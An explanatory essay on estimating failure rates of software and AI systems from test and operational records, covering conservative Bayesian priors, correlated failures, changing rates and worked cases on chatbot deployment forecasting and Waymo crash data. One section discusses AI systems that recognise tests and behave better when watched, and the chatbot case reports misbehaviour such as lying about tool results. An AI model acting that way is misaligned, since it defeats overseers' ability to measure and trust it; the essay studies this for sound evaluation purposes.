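R = [c + (1 − c)(1 − x)^(n + m)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − x)^n].

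R is only slightly reduced if x is close to 1, because a program that bad would almost certainly have failed during the first 1,000 signals, or if x is close to 0, because such a program would rarely fail during the next 1,000. The worst value lies between them. If c is 0.5 and m equals n, then R is (1 + y²)/(1 + y), where y is (1 − x)^n. R is smallest when y is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, which corresponds to an x of about 0.00088. A program with this failure probability has a 41% chance of getting through the first 1,000 signals without failing and a 59% chance of failing during the next 1,000.

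The posterior probability that the program will handle the next 1,000 signals is at least 82.8%. The same calculation gives the following minimum probabilities for other starting beliefs and periods.

| Probability of no faults before the test | Next 100 demands | Next 1,000 demands | Next 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |

As the period gets longer, the guaranteed probability falls towards c but never below it, because a fault-free program never fails. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that must handle 10,000 demands over its lifetime. An assessor could reach 90% confidence that it will never fail by showing that p is at most about 10^−5, which by the rule of three would take about 300,000 failure-free demands. A justified 90% probability that the system is fault-free would give the same confidence without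 any such demands. If c is zero and the assessor has no other prior belief, the guaranteed probability is zero however long the record. The worst-case prior could then put all its weight on a single high value of p, and no number of successes can change such a prior.

The shutdown program also shows how optimistic a uniform prior can be. If we keep the 50% probability of no faults but spread the other 50% evenly over failure probabilities between 0 and 1, the probability of a failure in the next 1,000 demands after 1,000 successes is 0.05%, compared with up to 17.2% in the worst case. Both figures use the same record and the same initial probability of no faults, so the 340-fold difference comes entirely from the assumption about how a faulty program would behave.

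The worst-case prior depends on the claim. With the prior used here, the test would raise the probability that the program is fault-free from 50% to 71%, but a cautious figure would be lower. If the only possible fault almost never caused a failure, 1,000 successes would leave the probability at about 50%.

### Records that contain failures

In this form of the method, a single failure invalidates the argument. A fault-free program cannot fail, so the assessor's probability that the program is fault-free drops to zero, and none of the assessor's other stated beliefs rules out a p close to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage. When a supposedly faultless product fails, the normal response is to withdraw it, find the fault and fix it, which creates a new product with a new prior. The method therefore suits a nuclear protection system better than a chatbot, which is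 certain to fail sometimes.

In November 2025, Salako and Muhammad extended the method with a general solution for records with failures, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible values of p into intervals and states a probability for each. Salako and Muhammad then derive the worst prior for any number of successes and failures. As before, this prior puts all the probability in each interval at a single point.

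Once the record contains a failure, the assessor needs at least three intervals for p. With two, the worst prior puts all of the lower interval's probability at p = 0, which the failure rules out, and all of the upper interval's at p = 1, so the guaranteed probability of future success is zero. A middle interval avoids this, but only if the assessor has evidence that p may well be very small without being zero.

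Salako and Muhammad compare their method with the uniform prior by counting how many demands each requires for a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. They set the boundaries between the three intervals at 10^−6 and 10^−4 and, for a fair comparison, give each interval the same probability as the uniform prior does.

| Failures in the record | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst prior for three intervals |
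|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 4 | 23,107 | 123,607 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

With no failures, the worst prior requires about ten times as many demands as a prior that spreads p evenly within each interval, although both give each interval the same probability. Some beliefs also make the claim impossible to support. For example, if the upper boundary of the middle interval were 0.0003 instead of 0.0001, one failure would rule out the 99% claim, however many successes followed.

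The uniform-prior figures follow a method for deciding how much more testing a program needs after a failure and a fix. Littlewood and Wright showed that keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, is more cautious than starting again and requiring another 4,602 successes. The total rises to 9,229 demands, so a program that failed on demand 100 would need 9,129 more, and even one that failed on demand 4,602 would need 4,627 more.

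### How much the prior decides

The main objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior belief and very little on the record. For the shutdown program, raising the assessor's prior probability of no faults from 50% to 90% cuts the worst-case chance of failure in the next 1,000 demands from 17.2% to 2.6%. To get the same reduction from testing, the plant would need about 10,000 failure-free demands instead of 1,000. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that partial priors strongly influence the result.

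The belief is also hard to justify from experience. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with a uniform prior and sees a development method succeed on n projects in a row should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). That probability reaches 90% after eight successes. Nobody can confirm that those eight programs were fault-free, only that no faults had been found in them.

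Strigini and Povyakalo reply that every Bayesian prediction depends on a prior, and that their method reduces the prior to one stated number that others can challenge. Using the uniform prior means making a much stronger assumption about faulty programs, which few of its users notice. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that a regulator use the worst case to see how much of a developer's claim depends on the developer's choice of prior. For programs whose earlier versions cannot be shown to be perfect, they replace the probability that the program is fault-free with the probability that p is extremely small.

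The reply is convincing when the prediction covers a much shorter period than the record. After 1,000 successes, starting beliefs of 50% and 90% give guaranteed probabilities of 97.4% and 99.6% that the next 100 demands will bring no failure, and many decisions would be the same with either. The reply is much weaker when the prediction covers a long period, because the guaranteed probability then falls towards the starting belief and the record contributes almost nothing.

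Reliability over long periods is even harder to guarantee for neural networks. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to networks that classify images, and note that some error is unavoidable if people disagree about the correct label. An assessor therefore can't usually claim that such a network is perfect, but might defend a 50% probability that its p is at most 10^−4. Given that belief and 1,000 failure-free demands, the probability that the next 1,000 will all succeed is at least 75%, not far below the 82.8% for a possibly perfect program. Over the next 100,000 demands, however, the guaranteed probability is close to zero, because a network with a p of 10^−4 would fail about ten times on average.

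## Checking that the rate is constant and the failures independent

Three thousand demands without a failure put p below 0.001 at 95% confidence, but only if p stayed the same throughout, each demand gave independent evidence, and future demands resemble past ones. The count alone cannot show whether these conditions hold, so an analyst has to check them using other information, such as dates, conversation labels, request types and the system's change history.

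### A rate that changes over time

The NRC handbook NUREG/CR-6823 includes the record of a new reactor that had 34 unplanned shutdowns in nine years, 15 of them in the first six months. The estimated rate therefore depends heavily on which period is used to calculate it.

| Window | Shutdowns | Rate per year | Chance of a year with no shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 15 | 30 | Practically zero |
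| All nine years | 34 | 3.8 | 2% |
| Last eight and a half years | 19 | 2.2 | 11% |

An average over the whole record always includes the early shutdowns. If the later shutdowns came evenly, an analyst using that average would have reported about 16 shutdowns a year at the end of the first year, 9 at the end of the second and 5 at the end of the fifth. The estimate would have kept falling long after the plant had stopped improving. An analyst could not detect this from the confidence bounds. For 34 shutdowns in nine years, the 95% lower and upper bounds are 2.8 and 5.0 a year, a range that excludes the later rate of 2.2.

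At a constant rate, the first six months would have had an average of 1.9 of the 34 shutdowns, and 15 or more in about one record in ten billion. Singling out the worst six months after seeing the data exaggerates the surprise, though not by nearly enough to matter here. The Laplace test avoids choosing a cut-off. It compares the average time of the n failures with the midpoint of the window T:

U = (average failure time − T/2) / (T/√(12n)).

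If the failure rate is constant, U falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. If the shutdowns were spread evenly within each of the two periods, their average time was 2.8 years, well before the midpoint of 4.5 years, and U is −3.9. A negative value means that failures became rarer. For a chatbot, the analyst should measure the failure times and T in requests instead of days, because a rise in failures per day may only reflect a rise in traffic. Some failures are discovered late, so the analyst should also wait for the newest part of the log to fill in before testing it.

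These checks are useless for records with few or no failures, which need them most. An analyst who compares the two halves of a log needs at least six failures to reject a constant rate at the 5% level, even if they all fall in the same half. With no failures there is nothing to test, and the analyst has to argue for a constant rate from knowledge of what changed and when.

An analyst can fix this for the reactor by using the later period, as long as something other than the shutdown count, such as the end of commissioning, marks its start. Starting the window where the record begins to look good gives a rate that is too low. If the failure probability is still changing, an estimate of p from any window will go out of date. Salako and Zhao suggest instead estimating the probability of failure-free operation over a future period.

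### New versions of an AI system

A year's log from one AI product may cover several different systems, because the operator may have replaced the model, rewritten the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message), connected new tools or added a filter. Whether a change is substantial enough to restart the count depends on which failure is being estimated.

| Change | Failures it may affect | What to do with older demands |
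|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Any | Start a new count |
| New system prompt | Possibly any | Run a sample of old requests on both versions before pooling |
| New tool, such as internet access | Those the tool makes possible, and those in tasks that use it | Start a new count for these failures, and consider pooling for others |
| New filter on replies | Those the filter can block | Run the filter on the logged replies and count again |

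Rerunning a filter works because the filter does not change the model's original replies. However, rerunning it cannot show what users would have done after a blocked reply, so this method suits single-turn failures better than long conversations.

Similar failure counts are weak grounds for pooling data from two versions. Suppose the old version failed twice in 4,000 demands and the new one has not failed in 1,000. Given two failures in total, the chance that both would occur in the old version is 64% if the versions have the same p, and still 20% if the new version fails five times as often. The record is therefore consistent with no change, but it does not rule out a serious deterioration.

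Older data can still help if the analyst can defend a limit on the harm done by the change. Suppose neither version has failed, in n_old and n_new demands, and the new p is at most h times the old one. The chance of two clean records is then at most about e^(−p(n_new + n_old/h)), where p is the new version's failure probability, so the 95% upper bound is approximately

3/(n_new + n_old/h).

With 10,000 old demands and 1,000 new ones, the new record alone gives a bound of 0.3%. If the change could have made the system up to five times worse, each old demand counts as a fifth of a new one and the bound is 0.1%. If the change certainly did no harm, the old demands count in full and the bound is 0.027%. The value of h has to come from evidence such as side-by-side tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a related Bayesian approach,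 developed by Littlewood and colleagues, that starts from evidence that a replacement is no worse than the system it replaces.

Operators also fix faults as they find them, so the record only partly describes the present system. Suppose an assistant failed three times in 10,000 demands, each time from a different fault, and the operator repaired each fault at once. If those were the only faults, the current p is zero. If there were thousands of rarely triggered faults, p is still about 0.0003 after the three repairs. On average, p lies between these extremes if the demands were alike and the repairs worked without adding faults. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the failure rate at the end of the record is then no higher, on average, than the rate over the whole record.

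Three failures in the first 1,000 demands followed by 9,000 successes suggest a few large faults, while evenly spaced failures suggest many small ones. It would be wrong to delete the repaired failures and claim 10,000 clean demands, because doing so would give any product a clean record. Littlewood and Wright's rule is safer, since it keeps the failures in the count and assumes that the repair changed nothing, but it still requires that the repair did no harm. That is hard to guarantee for an AI model, because retraining it or editing its instructions to correct one answer can change its answers to unrelated requests.

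### Failures that come in clusters

A chatbot that misreads a document early in a conversation may misquote it in every later reply. One user may keep asking for something the chatbot does badly. A broken search index can spoil thousands of unrelated conversations in an afternoon. In each case the failures are correlated, so a million turns provide less evidence than a million independent demands.

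For conversations of m turns in which any two turns have a correlation of ρ, the usual approximate correction is to divide the number of turns by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Correlation inflates the variance of the failure count by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect. When failures are rare and one turn has failed, each other turn in the same conversation has a probability of roughly ρ of failing too. In a conversation of ten turns with a ρ of 0.5, a failed turn therefore comes with 4.5 others on average, so the design effect is 5.5. A million turns then count as about 180,000 independent ones, and the zero-failure bound rises from 0.0003% to 0.00165%.

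| Cluster | Turns, m | Correlation, ρ | Design effect | A million turns count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 526,000 |
| Conversation | 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 182,000 |
| Conversation | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| User | 1,000 | 0.01 | 11 | 91,000 |

A weak correlation among the many turns of one user can therefore reduce the effective sample size more than a strong correlation within a short conversation. If a few heavy users supply most of the log, the analyst should check for correlation within users before checking within conversations.

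For rare failures and a failure-free record, this is the largest correction that a given m and ρ can require. If all ten turns share one outcome in half of the conversations and are independent in the other half, the correlation is still 0.5. But a million turns then count as 550,000, because each independent conversation gives ten separate chances to see a failure.

Estimating ρ requires observed failures. Suppose five ten-turn conversations contain 10, 5, 1, 1 and 1 failed turns, and the rest contain none. Averaged over the 18 failed turns, about 68% of the other turns in the same conversation also failed. This gives a ρ of about 0.68 and a design effect of 7.1, so the 18 failures carry about as much information as two or three independent ones. If the log contains no failures, the analyst can borrow ρ from a more common failure of a similar kind, or set ρ to 1 and count conversations instead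 of turns.

Failures with a shared cause cluster on particular days. If independent failures average two a day at a constant rate, the variance of the daily counts should also be about two. A variance of 12 means either that something links the failures or that the rate is changing, and the analyst has to read the incident reports to find out which. An outage that ruins 5,000 replies is better treated as one failure with 5,000 consequences. Exposure to outages is measured in time, regardless of how many replies the system produced. A month without an outage is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of as many as three a month.

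### Doubting independence in a failure-free record

The design effect requires a value for the correlation. Salako and Zhao's two papers of 2022 ask what an assessor can conclude while merely suspecting that some correlation exists. Both use a model in which each outcome depends on the one before. It has two unknowns, p and the probability g that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n successes in a row is

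(1 − p)[1 − (1 − g)p/(1 − p)]^(n − 1).

When g equals p, the demands are independent and the probability of passing a test of n demands is (1 − p)^n. When g is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and a long test provides about as much evidence as a test one-tenth as long with independent demands. When g is 1, every demand has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of passing is 1 − p for any n. A system with a p of 0.0002 would then have a 99.98% chance of passing a test of any length.

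Salako and Zhao first considered an assessor who has a complete prior for p, which gives no probability to p being exactly zero, and some prior probability for both positive and negative correlation. They derived the lowest probability that p is within a required limit after n successes. Their example uses a limit of 0.0001, the target for a secondary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, and a 5% prior probability for each kind of correlation. At first this lowest probability stays close to the figure for independent demands. It then grows more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero as the successes continue.

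They proved that the fall to zero happens whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability at all. A long enough run of successes is improbable for any system with independent outcomes and a p above zero. The same run is almost certain for a system that is just worse than the limit and whose outcomes all repeat the first, so under the worst-case prior this explanation eventually becomes the more probable one. Negative correlation had no visible effect in their calculations, since a system that alternates between success and failure is very unlikely to produce a long run without failures.

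In the second paper, the assessor has to state less, only a probability that p is below some engineering target. The paper also covers programs that may have no faults, and for these programs the guaranteed confidence no longer collapses. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 5% probability of positive correlation, the confidence rises towards 93% and levels off. Reaching 99% would require a correlation probability below about 0.7%, however much testing is done.

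When the program cannot be perfect, a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper bound on p. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the engineering target is a p of 0.00001 and the system passes 100,000 tests. Assuming independence gives a 99% bound of 0.000047. Allowing a 0.35% probability of positive correlation raises the bound to 0.1.

A few failures can restore confidence because a record containing both successes and failures rules out the theory that every outcome repeats the first. A long enough run of later successes can then bring the guaranteed confidence close to 100%, although each failure greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. But if the failures were isolated and the assessor initially thought positive correlation at least as likely as meeting the engineering target, the guaranteed confidence is zero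 however many successes follow.

Assuming independence gives the most optimistic estimates when a system that surely has some faults has run for a long time without failing. The assumption does much less harm if the record is short, the suspicion of positive correlation is very slight, or a few failures precede a long run of successes. Salako and Zhao advise checking each case.

The guaranteed confidence falls to zero only if runs can be of unlimited length. Tests that are all too easy, or a judging program that never detects a failure, would produce the same pattern, even though unlimited runs may seem far-fetched for a chatbot. More tests of the same kind cannot rule out either problem, but an assessor can check the judging program by planting known errors, and check the difficulty with new tests from a different source. Being able to limit the length of the runs also helps a great deal.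 With the target of 0.00001 and a required limit of 0.0001, ruling out runs that average more than five failures is enough to make the guaranteed confidence approach 100% again as successes accumulate.

### A new mix of demands

Even a perfectly steady system can acquire a new p when its users change. Suppose an assistant fails on one in 10,000 everyday questions and one in 200 legal questions. In the past, 10% of its questions were legal, so its average p was

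0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00059.

The company then sells the assistant to law firms, and legal questions rise to half of the total. The average p rises to 0.00255, more than four times its old value, although the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before. A log of 100,000 past questions with 59 failures would have given a 95% upper bound of 0.00073. That bound was valid for the old mix of questions, but the new p is 3.5 times the bound.

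If the share of each type in the log differs from its share in current use, the log's overall failure rate may be misleading. If the log contains enough failures of each type, the analyst can reweight the separate failure rates to match current use, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. A large failure-free log can still give a weak bound if it contains few questions of a type that is now common. Suppose it contains 1,000 questions, of which ten are legal. The upper bound on the failure probability is 0.3% for that mix but 13% for a mix that is half legal, because ten successes are compatible with a system that fails on a quarter of legal questions. To lower the second bound, the analyst needs more legal questions, and a further 10,000 everyday ones would make no difference.

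Reweighting also assumes that questions within a type are about equally difficult. If law firms ask harder legal questions than the public did, the old failure rate for legal questions is too low. Wiesbrock proposes describing a system's operating conditions in a structured model, attaching a probability to each, and subdividing them into classes until testers can treat the inputs within each class alike. Testers can then use the model to draw representative tests and re-evaluate old results, which Wiesbrock demonstrates for driverless trains. The model requires good estimates of how often each condition occurs. For a chatbot these estimates can go out of date quickly, partly because the chatbot's behaviour affects the demands it receives. People stop asking for what it does badly, and once someone publishes a trick that defeats its safeguards, many others try it.

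### Systems that behave differently in tests

An AI system may recognise a test from an invented company name, an unusually tidy task or a familiar puzzle. If it then behaves differently, the tests measure a mix of two failure probabilities, one for demands it treats as tests and another for demands it treats as real.

Suppose a system recognises 80% of tests and never fails on those, but fails on one in 1,000 demands that it believes are real. Then p is 0.0002 in testing but five times as high in use, if the system takes every request in use as real. A failure-free run of 3,000 tests appears to put p below 0.001, but only about 600 of those tests are informative about real use, so the proper bound is about 0.005. If the system recognised every test, no amount of testing would bound p in real use. Tests can also overestimate p, because a system that concludes that nothing real is at stake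 may take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

Analysts can check whether the system behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same tasks in two forms, one obviously artificial and one resembling ordinary use. A clear difference in failure rates suggests that it does. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, because the system may have recognised both forms as tests. Replaying real requests from the log makes a test harder to recognise, though simulated tools or accounts may still reveal it.

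Counts from tests and from use should stay separate until a comparison on similar demands justifies pooling them. Counts from use avoid the problem of the system recognising a test, unless it also behaves better when it believes that someone is watching. But in use nobody knows the right answer in advance, so more failures escape notice. If tests produce no failures and the log of real use contains several on similar requests, the log is the better guide to p. If the log has the lower failure rate, the analyst should check how well anyone looked for failures in it before concluding that the system does better in use.

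## Two worked cases: chat traffic and driverless cars

Two published records are large enough to try these methods on real AI systems. One is a set of chatbot replies, in which most recorded failures are frequent and fairly mild. The other covers driverless taxi journeys, where the worst failure is so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles should include only a handful of deaths.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

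*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting, before a model's release, how often it will misbehave. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders checked these replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share they flagged became the forecast for that kind. After the release, the same graders checked replies from real use.

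The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about what a tool had returned, and compared the forecasts with the rates observed in real use from day 7 to day 21 after release.

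In this study, each turn is a demand. The graders judged only the last reply in each sampled conversation, so failures that cluster within a conversation barely reduce the effective sample size. One user may still have supplied several conversations, however. The sample leaves out business accounts, coding agents, access through other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file, so its rates apply to ordinary ChatGPT use.

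Replayed conversations are also hard to recognise as tests. A GPT-5.2 detector classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is fairly easy to achieve here because some categories are over 100 times as frequent as others and the frequent ones tend to stay frequent. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. Correlation on this scale also ignores errors by a constant factor, so forecasts that were all ten times too low could still have a correlation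 of 1.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered the comparison with the previous rate as their main hypothesis. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the actual counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis slightly favoured the simulation, partly because someone had entered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

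| Category, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation predicted more accurately than the previous rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, nobody knows before a release which categories will change. The simulation is more useful for predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, which it did correctly for 84% of changes of that size across the three forecast releases.

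Its worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Chance cannot explain a gap this large. If the forecast drew on all 200,000 of the GPT-5.2 conversations, 1.7 per 100,000 means about three flagged replies, and the 95% upper bound for a count of three is 3.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was nine times that bound. The bound allows for chance in the sample, but not for a sample generated under the wrong conditions.

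The problem with the test conditions here seems to have been technical. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product. They estimated that without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The mix of conversations mattered less. Even forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent traffic.

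Coding agents are harder to replay, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and outside services. The team had another model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and other records, an AI judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

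### Rates that moved between releases

The rates changed from week to week, which would have made them hard to estimate even with a perfect replay. For the median category, rates varied more within one release than from one release to the next, but for the most changeable categories the reverse was true. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during each release, so the weekly variation does not come from a fixed system.

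Some of it must also be chance. GPT-5.1's 200,000 conversations covered four weeks, or about 50,000 a week. At that volume, a behaviour with a steady rate of five per 100,000 would average 2.5 cases a week, and could easily show one case in one week and four in the next. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a rate measured over days 7 to 21 as a property of the model that will hold for months.

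The graders also introduce error. A specificity of 99.99% would still give a false-flag rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is higher than the total measured rate in five of the 20 categories. The graders' specificity must therefore be above 99.99% in those five, but the measured rates alone do not show how many of the flags are false. Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fairer but does not correct the errors in either rate.

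### The smallest new failure the audit could reliably find

A new model may misbehave in a way that no grader checks for. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a separate automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour, and calculated how common one would have to be for the search to almost certainly find it. They assumed that there are at most ten new kinds and that the search always finds a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. They accepted a 5% risk of missing at least one kind, which allows a 0.5% risk for each.

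The threshold θ is then the rate at which a sample of N = 700,000 turns has a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than ten failures. This is the exact upper bound for nine failures at 99.5% confidence.

For rare failures, this probability depends only on the expected number of cases, Nθ, and reaches 0.5% when Nθ is 20.0. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 0.0029%, or one turn in 35,000. The table shows how much each assumption adds.

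| Cases needed for discovery | Possible kinds of failure | Expected cases, Nθ | Threshold θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.00043% |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.00076% |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 0.0022% |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 0.0029% |
| 100 | 10 | 127.6 | 0.018% |

The first row uses the rule of three for a single kind of failure, named in advance, that a grader would catch every time. If such a grader found no failures in 700,000 turns, the bound of 0.00043% would still allow about 4,300 failures in a billion turns. The study's own threshold is nearly seven times higher and would allow about 29,000.

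The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. How reassuring this is depends on whether ten cases are enough for the search to find a new kind. The main evidence that they are is that the search would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues call this limited support because that behaviour was fairly common. If the search needed 100 cases, the threshold would be about six times higher.

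Neither bound is low enough for rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a sample of one million conversations contains no such failure is (1 − 10^−7)^1,000,000, or about 90%, and for 700,000 it is 93%. A service that handled a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures. A sample would need 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

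### Crashes in 271 million driverless miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. In 2020 Zhao, Salako and colleagues reported in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads.

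By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It publishes its crash rates for five urban areas alongside a benchmark for human drivers on similar streets, and counts every crash regardless of fault. The upper bounds below use approximate crash counts, calculated from the published differences and percentages.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | 95% upper bound | Human benchmark |
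|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.21 |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for any of these differences. Three crashes are normally too few to estimate a rate well, but human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, so even the upper bound on the driverless rate is about a seventh of the human rate.

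A passenger may prefer a probability per ride. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Its total grew by 50.7 million miles between March and June, or 3.9 million a week, which is nearly eight miles per ride including the empty trips between passengers. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that makes roughly one for every 190,000 rides. (Infobae puts the distance at two million miles a week, about half of what Waymo's totals imply.)

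The human benchmark is the less certain half of the comparison. It is based on police reports, and Waymo raises the injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark is not adjusted for time of day, which also affects crash rates. Critics cited by Infobae object that the average human-driven vehicle may be old and its driver distracted, so the comparison may mainly demonstrate the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection concerns why Waymo's cars crash less and does not change the upper bounds on their crash rates.

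An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of US car insurers, covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that injury crashes were 81% rarer, but that in Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The miles date from 2021 to 2024, so the study supports Waymo's current figures but does not verify them, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out.

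Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so it lists a 100% reduction for each. In Los Angeles, with 67 million miles, the zero-failure bound is 0.045 per million miles, well below the benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35, above the benchmark of 0.22. A fleet that had serious crashes as often as Atlanta's human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none over that distance.

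The total also combines driving since 2019, though both the software and the territory have changed in that time. Waymo's previous edition, which covers driving through March 2026, implies 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, or 0.71 per million. The next three months added about 27 in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million. If the rate had been constant throughout, 34 crashes would be expected in those three months, and 27 or fewer would occur about one time in ten. The cars may have improved, but the drop could also be due to chance or to injuries that were not yet known.

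### Deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and they include at least one death. A Tucson.com article, *Data*, found one in the federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. An analyst who counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo car has at least one, but might have none if the count includes only deaths caused by the Waymo car's driving.

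Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so probably no more than three crashes were fatal, although the count could omit one if a police report is missing. The table gives the bound for each possible number of fatal crashes.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to get below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
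| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

None of these bounds is below the human rate of 1.09. A fleet that killed people as often as human drivers would have a 21% chance of recording one death or none over this distance. Clubic likewise reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a separate analysis of fatal crashes.

At its latest pace, Waymo would reach 435 million miles in about ten months. With no further deaths, the bound would then fall to 1.09, though the true confidence would be a little below 95%, as in any test extended after a failure. The comparison would still be rough, because the human rate covers the whole country, including motorways and country roads, while Waymo's published record covers city streets.

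Serious crashes are clearly rarer for driverless cars than for human drivers. We can infer the death rate from them only if a serious crash is no more likely to kill someone when a driverless car is involved. That may well be true, but three serious crashes are too few to check it.

### Adding prior belief to road testing

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adds prior knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference, and their 2020 paper extends the analysis. An assessor states a probability θ that the car has met its developer's goal ε, which Zhao and colleagues set at one hundredth of human drivers' death rate per mile. The assessor also states a minimum possible rate of one death per 10^15 miles, since a tyre or an engine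 can always fail.

If there have been no deaths, the worst prior puts θ at the goal itself and the remaining probability just above the human rate p. After n miles, the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is therefore at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

This probability reaches 95% when n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/(p − ε). With a prior belief of 90%, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death, compared with 476 million at 10%. The distance is shorter at 90% because the miles only have to raise the probability from 90% to 95%. A prior belief of 50% gives 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief on safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, that are simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. They concede that nobody yet knows how to justify beliefs strong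 enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

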